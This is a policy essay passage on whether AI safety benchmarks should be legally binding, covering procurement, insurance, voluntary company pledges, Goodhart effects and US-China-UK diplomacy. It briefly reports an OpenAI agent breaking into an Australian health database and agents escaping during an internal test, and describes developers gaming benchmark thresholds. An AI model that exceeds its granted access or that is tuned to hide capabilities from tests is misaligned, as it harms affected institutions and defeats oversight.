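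The principles would also need more detail. A regulator can check whether a company has run a particular test and let others examine the logs more easily than it can check whether the company's safety standards are "rigorous". If the signatories' common framework produced a benchmark, access could depend on taking the test. This would be easier to defend under trade rules than a requirement to sign a declaration, because a developer with a safe model could qualify regardless of its politics.

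A government can also use access to punish or to bargain. In June 2026, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took them offline to comply. Anthropic said the potential security issue the government raised did not justify these steps, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). G7 leaders then discussed a way around the restrictions for "trusted partners", either countries or companies, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. An agreed benchmark could help decide such cases by showing which models are dangerous enough to restrict, but it could also give a government a respectable reason to cut off a rival.

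Companies also have some leverage. In 2024, Apple delayed AI features in the EU and Meta withheld a model there, both citing European rules. A small market that imposed a demanding test might go without the best models, so countries such as Kenya and Barbados have a strong reason to set conditions jointly with larger markets.

### Buyers, insurers and contracts

A government that does not want to regulate AI can still set conditions on what it buys. American agencies generally require cloud services to meet security controls based on a NIST catalogue before using them, and companies that want the business comply. An agency could similarly ask for a flaw-finding score. The WTO's agreement on government procurement says agencies should base technical specifications on international standards where these exist, but China and many other countries have not joined the agreement.

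A poor benchmark could do harm here. Shaik and colleagues found that one small DeepSeek model scored close to zero on a multiple-choice test of social bias because it often wrote text such as "Okay" instead of choosing A, B or C. A purchasing officer who saw only the score might reject the model as extremely biased. The rankings also varied between tests. Gemma 2-2B did well on three and a Llama model led a fourth, so the agency's choice of benchmark could determine the winner.

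Insurers may be stricter than government buyers because they pay when something goes wrong. They have long used ratings such as TL-30 to price insurance for the contents of a safe. An insurer could similarly offer cheaper cover to a hospital whose AI supplier has passed a safeguard test. But insurers would first need to know how well the score predicts losses, and nobody has much data on rare disasters. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from ordinary liability policies. Unclear liability is another obstacle. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the governments that signed the Paris text have promised to address it for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

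Contracts can spread a standard quickly without legislation. Five card companies founded a council in 2006 that sets the main security standard for payment cards. A shop that wants to accept cards promises its bank to follow the standard, and can face fees or lose the right to take cards if it doesn't. When the council published version 4.0 in March 2022, it gave businesses two years to switch. Cloud companies could write a similar clause into their agreements with AI developers, requiring tests on the current version of the custodian's benchmark. But the two sides can agree to drop the clause, and an outsider whose computer is attacked usually cannot enforce it.

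### Promises that companies can change

The weakest arrangements rely on companies to keep their word. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to publish their plans before the Paris summit of February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company could choose its own tests and thresholds, so the promise was less demanding than it sounded.

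The record is mixed. By early 2025, the number of signatories had grown to 20, and METR counted 12 companies with published safety policies. xAI had only a draft by the February deadline. It promised a final version within three months but did not publish it until August. That same month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it had kept its promises, and the wording was loose enough for both sides to have a case. Still, the commitments probably led some companies to write policies they would not otherwise have written, and outsiders could then hold the companies to those policies.

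Anthropic had gone further than most companies by pledging to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and it introduced safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one careful developer could leave less careful ones to set the pace. The concern is reasonable, but it applies to every voluntary pause in a competitive industry, so such a promise is least reliable when competition is strongest.

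President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Its reported terms include no common test and no score at which a company must stop. The external auditor is an improvement on the Seoul commitments, provided it can see enough and publish what it finds.

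Ordinary consumer law can make some promises enforceable. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, obtained a binding order in 2012 and imposed a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating that order. A developer that advertised a benchmark score it had not earned, or a safety test it had not run, could face a similar case.

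California's SB 53 prohibits large frontier AI developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their safety frameworks. A developer may still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

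## The case for legal force, premise by premise

The argument for making a benchmark legally binding needs four premises.

1. Frontier AI can do harm across borders, so national rules leave gaps.
2. A benchmark score tracks danger well enough to justify a legal duty.
3. Companies will not keep testing voluntarily when testing puts them at a disadvantage.
4. The states that matter would accept the duty.

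The case for legal force depends on all four premises. If harm stayed within national borders, each country could deal with its own developers. If benchmark scores did not track danger, the law would fall on the wrong companies. If voluntary testing kept working, a law would add little. And if the United States and China refused to join, the law would not cover most frontier developers.

### Harm abroad, law at home

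On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Australia can investigate the intrusion under its own law, but it had no say in how OpenAI, an American company, tested its agents beforehand. At the Security Council that day, France argued more broadly that AI makes it easier to get cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A virus designed with that knowledge could spread from one country to others.

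Few critics dispute any of this, but some object that governments could act now under existing laws. AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, made this objection to the Finnish-Norwegian Call in September. Its managing director, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed the effort but said politicians had misunderstood the problem, because society is losing control of the companies rather than of a technology. A worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate, and the companies can carry on meanwhile. According to cash.ch, a Swiss financial news site, he thinks the EU and the US government could already hold leading developers to account by enforcing European legislation and the laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He expects the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

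Spielkamp is right that a few governments hold most of the power. American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, so two governments could regulate most of the frontier without a treaty. But the existing laws are weaker than he suggests. Under the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on computer crime, states agree to punish unauthorised access "when committed intentionally", and prosecutors would struggle to show that OpenAI intended its agents to escape. A negligence claim would fit better, but it could be brought only after the damage was done. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of general-purpose models can be fined €1 billion only if its annual turnover is above about €33 billion.

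His plan also depends on the developers' home governments being willing to act. If the US government decides that no law needs enforcing, Australia can't make it test the next agent. A binding international rule would fill that gap, and the consent of a few states matters more to such a rule than the consent of all 193.

Britain is already an example of the delay that worries Spielkamp. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could require tests of at least one leading developer without other countries' agreement. A government can enforce its own law while it negotiates, as the EU is doing, but negotiations also give a reluctant government a respectable reason to wait.

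### When a measure becomes a target

A law does not need a perfect measure of danger. A careful driver at 60 may be safer than a drunk one at 40, but speed is easy to measure and tracks risk closely enough for a law to use. However, a driver can get a lower reading only by slowing down, while a developer can change a benchmark score without making the model safer.

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, while writing about the money supply, that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control.

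A capability threshold gives developers a reason to score low. US export rules on chips show how this can work. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded both a limit on computing performance and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on the speed of the links between chips. Within weeks, Nvidia had announced a version of its A100 chip for China with the same computing performance but with links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The US government rewrote the rule a year later. Similarly, a developer facing a 60% threshold on the flaw-finding benchmark could train its model to overlook planted memory errors in short programs, while leaving it just as good at other kinds of attack. Safeguard tests tempt developers to score high by training the model on the kinds of request the test contains.

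The second part of the objection is false assurance. A low score may mean only that the testers gave up too early, but a buyer who sees an official pass will probably relax.

The best reply is that a score should be grounds for scrutiny but never for clearance. Suppose developers submit 100 models to the flaw-finding benchmark over several years. Ten are dangerous, meaning an unskilled attacker could do serious damage with them, but nobody knows which ten.

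| Score | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Below 60% | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The test gives 18 false alarms and misses two dangerous models. If the law clears every model below 60%, it officially certifies both. The test is still informative, since 10% of all models are dangerous but only 2.7% of those below 60% are. The mistake is in certifying the models below the line, because a hospital would take a certificate to mean that it can stop worrying.

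A law could instead ban every model above the line. That would stop eight dangerous models, at the price of 18 harmless ones.

Under a trigger rule, the 26 models go to a second laboratory for a month of expert examination. Because a month's delay costs much less than a ban, the law can set a lower threshold. At 50%, for example, the test flags nine of the dangerous models and 36 of the harmless ones. If the experts hold back eight of the nine and two of the 36, the law stops as many dangerous models as the ban did, but only two harmless ones instead of 18. The 45 examinations would cost €90 million at €2 million each, which is little compared with the sales lost by banning 16 more harmless models.

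Gaming would weaken both rules. If developers learned to keep three additional dangerous models below the 60% line, five of the 77 models below it would be dangerous, or 6.5%, and a certificate would be much less reliable. With a trigger rule, the regulator could also examine some low scorers at random. If it examined ten of the 77, it would have about an even chance of including at least one of the five dangerous models.

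This reply answers most of the objection, at least for a test that tracks danger as well as the invented one does. Nobody has shown that a real benchmark does, because nobody knows which real models are dangerous. Journalists and buyers would also tend to assume that a model had passed if it did not trigger an examination. The examination also needs experts who can tell dangerous models from harmless ones more reliably than the benchmark can.

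### Competition and early law

Voluntary testing is well established in the United States. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, to evaluate their models before release. In June, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing and doesn't mention testing. The only stated purpose of the 30 days is to identify which models the scheme covers.

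These arrangements have not yet been tested by a result that would seriously hurt a company's business. A month's delay may do little harm if rivals wait too, but a lot if they don't. Companies have dropped or stretched promises since 2024, which suggests that many would not keep to the arrangements under that pressure. Yoshua Bengio rejects the idea that they have no choice. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him telling the Council that "The race is not a law of nature." He said that the companies claim they would slow down if they could, and that they can. This is a fair criticism of the companies' excuses, but it doesn't make voluntary testing more reliable. Someone who thinks the companies are choosing badly has more reason to want a law, and Bengio does want licensing for frontier AI.

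The objection is that a law passed while the methods are immature may keep bad ones in use, as happened with European car tests. Until 2017, EU carmakers measured fuel use and carbon dioxide on a gentle laboratory cycle that dated from the previous century. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that real emissions from new cars were about 9% above the official figures in 2001 and 42% above them in 2015, as carmakers got better at the test. Work on a replacement had begun in the late 2000s, but drivers, tax offices and regulators went on using the old figures because the law was based on them.

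### The evidence dilemma

Waiting is risky too, and the UN Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 describes the problem as an "evidence dilemma". In Kumari's account, policymakers need evidence to regulate AI, but by the time they have enough, the technology may have changed. Tanner and colleagues describe a slightly different risk, that clear evidence will arrive too late to act on. The evidence in Kumari's version is always about earlier models, while in Tanner and colleagues' version it is good because it comes from serious harm that has already happened.

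The same report found that the capacity of AI agents on software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods for controlling them lag behind. At that rate, a year-long study describes systems between three and eight times less capable than those in use when it ends. Over the three years a typical ISO standard takes, the factor is between 35 and 512.

The dilemma alone doesn't support either side. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand", according to IPS Journal. The Panel's report could be read as support for that view, or equally for acting before the understanding is complete. The Panel's co-chairs declined to recommend either course because they thought recommendations would politicise its work.

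A law can avoid part of the problem by setting the duty and leaving the method open. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to check that the medicine was safe. The next year, Congress passed a law that required adequate safety tests "by all methods reasonably applicable". It did not list the methods, so regulators could ask for better tests as the science improved. The Panel itself draws a parallel with medicines and aviation, where outside safety checks are compulsory.

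The case for legal force also depends on what the duty requires. A duty to run tests and share the results gives governments evidence they lack, and if it turns out to be useless, a legislature can repeal it with little harm done. Wrongly requiring a model to be held back would do much more harm.

An open-ended duty, though, needs a regulator who can recognise an adequate test, and it is doubtful that any regulator can do so for AI. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI wrote to the British prime minister in November that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. A law that required proof of safety for such systems would, for now, amount to a ban. Some supporters would welcome a ban, but that is a different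 proposal from a benchmark.

### What Washington refuses

The US government's position has been consistent at the UN. Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, he had told the Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, as Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* recounts approvingly. On 19 November 2026, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would control and stifle AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he also called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management.

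Other US statements fit this pattern less clearly. After meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said that both leaders want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant national or bilateral rules. The United States also signs multinational texts on AI when it supports their purpose. In June, it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of growth through AI.

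The current administration will most likely discuss testing and share warnings, but not accept a rule that another body can change or enforce. That would rule out most versions of a binding benchmark.

### What Beijing offers

China's stated position sounds far more favourable. In April, one of its ambassadors called the UN the main channel for governing AI, according to China Daily (2026). In July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. He said AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation" and not one country's solo performance, Fortune (2026) reports.

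China is also building its own institutions. The agreement on WAICO, its AI cooperation organisation, had 29 original signatories, and representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam added their signatures on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their evaluation skills and benchmarking resources. The academy's invitation is the closest of these moves to a common benchmark.

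Supporting common standards is easy for China until somebody proposes that foreign testers examine unreleased Chinese models. Xi also warned in his speech that countries should together oppose "overstretching" the idea of national security in AI, a long-standing Chinese complaint about American restrictions. Beijing would presumably reject any scheme that enforced its rules by withholding chips. Washington therefore objects to the institution itself, while Beijing would object to the most obvious penalty for staying out of it.

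### What the two have agreed

In September, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. The level of seriousness needed to trigger an alert was also unclear (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

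The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for more coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. China's account says Trump also called for cooperation, but it describes no agreed safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement. Bessent also referred to both "any military decisions" and "major" military actions, which would be very different promises. Public accounts of the summit do not make clear whether the dialogue itself met in November as planned.

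All this is thin, but the exchange on testing could matter. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It did not enter into force until December 1990, largely because they could not agree on how to measure an explosion. Shock waves travel more easily through the rock under the main Soviet test site than under Nevada, so American instruments overestimated the size of Soviet tests, and American officials accused Moscow of cheating. In 1988, each side brought its own equipment to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The threshold became usable only once the two governments had a shared way to measure explosions. An American and a Chinese institute could begin in the same way, by running one open-weight model on the same tasks and comparing the results.

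### Britain's compact

Britain wants to bring both powers into one agreement. Andy Burnham, its prime minister since July, has presented the country as an "honest broker" that could use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to arrange a global deal (Stanciuc 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he hopes leaders will adopt a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). The compact would keep humans in control of AI systems, require developers to be open about risks and report incidents, let independent experts assess how companies manage those risks, and ensure that the public benefits.

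AISI is expected to propose international technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami later in December 2026. If it does, the compact will be the only 2026 proposal with draft standards to accompany its principles.

The politics look harder. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek retelling of a Politico report, quotes an unnamed official who wants something close to a "coalition of the willing". Another source thinks success would be a huge win for middle powers. But the compact would need American and Chinese consent, few people know what form it will take, and Burnham will probably start with private talks rather than make a substantial move in Miami.

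The report compares his plan with Gordon Brown's work on financial regulation when Britain last chaired the G20, after the 2008 crash. The comparison is useful because the bank capital rules that followed were never a treaty. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors, agreed on common standards, which each country put into its own law. A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, argues that the committee works because its members have roughly the same job at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, she notes, and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. A compact built on the Basel model would need national regulators that mostly do not exist yet.

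### Countries without a laboratory

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, and they have different priorities. Before the Geneva Dialogue, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Kumari cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

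These governments have shown some interest in safety, and Kenya, Singapore and South Africa all signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call. But a country that struggles to get access to AI may see a compulsory test as one more reason for companies to serve it last. These governments would probably be more willing to support a scheme that paid for local testers and included local languages. China's organisation is competing for their support and offers development alongside safety.

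### A scheme without Washington and Beijing

According to Infocom, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, wants the Call to build momentum until both powers join, and believes some guardrails would serve their interests. They may not join for years, so it matters what the others could do without them.

The former OECD official is optimistic that governments can act quickly. She notes that they quickly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and a task force against money laundering in 1989. The United States was a founding member of both. But her third example, a 15% minimum tax on large companies agreed in 2021, lost American support, and she says the effort unravelled.

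The designers of the global minimum tax foresaw that a company's home country might stay out, so they let other countries collect the missing tax from the company's foreign subsidiaries. After Trump withdrew the United States in 2025 and Congress considered a retaliatory tax, the participating countries agreed to exempt American groups from that rule. But the rules each country could apply at home survived American pressure, and many countries still charge 15% on profits earned in their own territory, including those of American companies.

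For AI, this suggests that a coalition could set conditions for models sold on its own market but would have trouble enforcing rules inside a laboratory in California. Members could still bind their own developers, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. They could also test any open-weight model, including the leading Chinese ones, without permission and with its safeguards removed. If one scored 62% on the flaw-finding benchmark, they could warn their banks and require cloud companies on their territory to wait for a second test before hosting the model, though anyone could still download a copy.

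American models that run only on their developers' servers would be harder to test. To test them with the safeguards off, the coalition would have to make such testing a condition of sale, and its market would have to be large enough for companies to agree.

The coalition could not see models before release or watch how companies use them internally. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, so this scheme would not have prevented it. The coalition could still keep a benchmark running, with corrected tasks and a record of results, until a later American administration took a different view. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and by then the custodian would probably be using its third set of tasks.

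### Where the disagreement lies

Hardly anyone denies that AI can do harm across borders, and the main dispute on that point is whether to enforce existing laws first. Many people also accept that voluntary testing is fragile. In November, even Dario Amodei, whose company would have to comply, proposed principles for legislation that include testing, auditing and independent evaluators. People who accept both premises but still oppose early legal force mostly doubt the tests.

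Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether a benchmark score reflects how dangerous a model is, and whether the US and Chinese governments would accept a legal duty based on such scores. Research can help answer the first question, for example by checking whether high-scoring models are later involved in more serious incidents.

How much either question matters depends on the duty. A duty to publish a score requires little more than a test that two laboratories can repeat, but a duty to hold back a model requires good evidence that the score predicts harm. The second duty is also the kind of control Trump has said he will not allow.
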